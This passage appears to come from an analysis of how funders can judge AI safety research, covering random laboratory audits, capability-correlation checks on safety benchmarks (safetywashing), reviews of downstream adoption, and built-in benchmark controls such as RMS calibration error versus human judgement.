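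The audits in this simulation worked because audited laboratories, and those connected to them, were assumed to become more careful afterwards, not because penalties were large. At a lower audit rate of 1.35%, audits prevented the decline in 71% of simulations when auditors closed the worst third of audited laboratories, and in 90% when they closed none. Without the assumption of greater care, the figure was 0.4%. Audits also failed completely when the laboratories were careless from the start, which Barnett and colleagues say may be the real situation.

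The paper puts the cost of auditing 1.94% of papers at $169 for each paper published, or about $8,700 for each paper audited, which is roughly an auditor's monthly pay. Elsewhere it assumes one month of work for every ten papers audited, which would make the audits about ten times cheaper. It also mentions that Science Foundation Ireland, a public funder, had introduced random audits of laboratory scientists' experimental details and data, but it gives no results.

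A capabilities correlation is much easier to check than a laboratory's history. A funder with the saved scores for every model could recompute the correlation for every applicant and try other panels at the same time. Because every applicant would be checked, losing the award would be a sufficient penalty. Random audits would then be needed only for what a recalculation can't reveal, such as earlier versions of the benchmark and runs the team never reported.

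### Reviewing who used the result

None of the remedies so far measures how much a publication speeds up AI development, which is the externality that funders care about most. Funders could at least look for signs of it by checking, two or three years after publication, whether developers had adopted the method or code, what they used it for, and whether something similar was already available.

The X-Risk Sheet would provide predictions to check. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika judged that the faster text-generation code for the text-game benchmark Jiminy Cricket had little marginal impact. A reviewer could count how many later projects used the code and ask their developers what they would have used instead. A funder that kept records of such predictions could learn which researchers tend to underestimate their effect, and for which kinds of project underestimates are common.

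A review comes too late to prevent the harm, and it can't establish with any certainty what would have happened without the publication. Companies may also keep their use of a method secret. Authors have little control over what strangers do with a result, but they could make it look unused by giving the useful part a different name or publishing it separately. Holding back part of a prize until the review would give authors a reason to care about the outcome, but also to hide it.

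### Built-in controls or human judgement

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should build the control for capability into the benchmark, because developers ignore instructions about how to use benchmarks. They give the example of Google DeepMind using BBQ's disambiguated comparison questions as a safety metric. They also expect that once a benchmark becomes popular, there will be strong pressure to raise its score in the easiest way, which is often to build a more capable model.

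Their preferred example, RMS calibration error, had a low correlation with accuracy for chat models, base models (2.5%) and image classifiers (15.2%). The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was above 95% in all three groups. RMS calibration error needs no adjustment because it leaves out refinement, the part of the Brier score that rewards high accuracy.

Norms do sometimes work. Ren and colleagues note that researchers who study anomaly detection commonly hold the model constant when they compare methods, which has much the same effect as a built-in control. This convention may persist because those researchers compare techniques, whereas a company announcing a new model has to compare different models.

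The alternative is to have a person make the judgment, with the correlation as information. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire works this way and has no total score. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* similarly called correlations a starting point. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also limits the method to benchmarks on which researchers compete to improve the score, and leaves out those that only show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Someone has to decide which kind a new benchmark is, because a correlation can't show this.

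Human judgement is open to gaming too. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people accept ordinary capability research as safety research because a safety team or well-known safety researcher released it. Applicants may find it easier to impress a judge who knows them than to game a formula. In the *TASTE* study, even experienced safety researchers often disagreed about proposals before discussing them.

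The two positions partly concern different people. A built-in control limits what developers can do with a finished benchmark, but it does not restrain a designer who wants a low correlation, because that designer also writes the definition. A judge can ask the designer why the correlation is low and demand the checks described above, but cannot influence how companies later advertise their scores. Funders can therefore ask for a built-in control where the safety property allows one, as with calibration, and let people who see the correlation with its interval decide on the grant.

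Built-in controls also become less effective over time. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as developers adopt new training methods, because a new method can make a safety property correlate with capabilities when it previously did not. They would welcome this as progress, since the property would then improve as models become more capable. But a funder that judges benchmarks by a fixed pass mark would see the benchmark as starting to fail.
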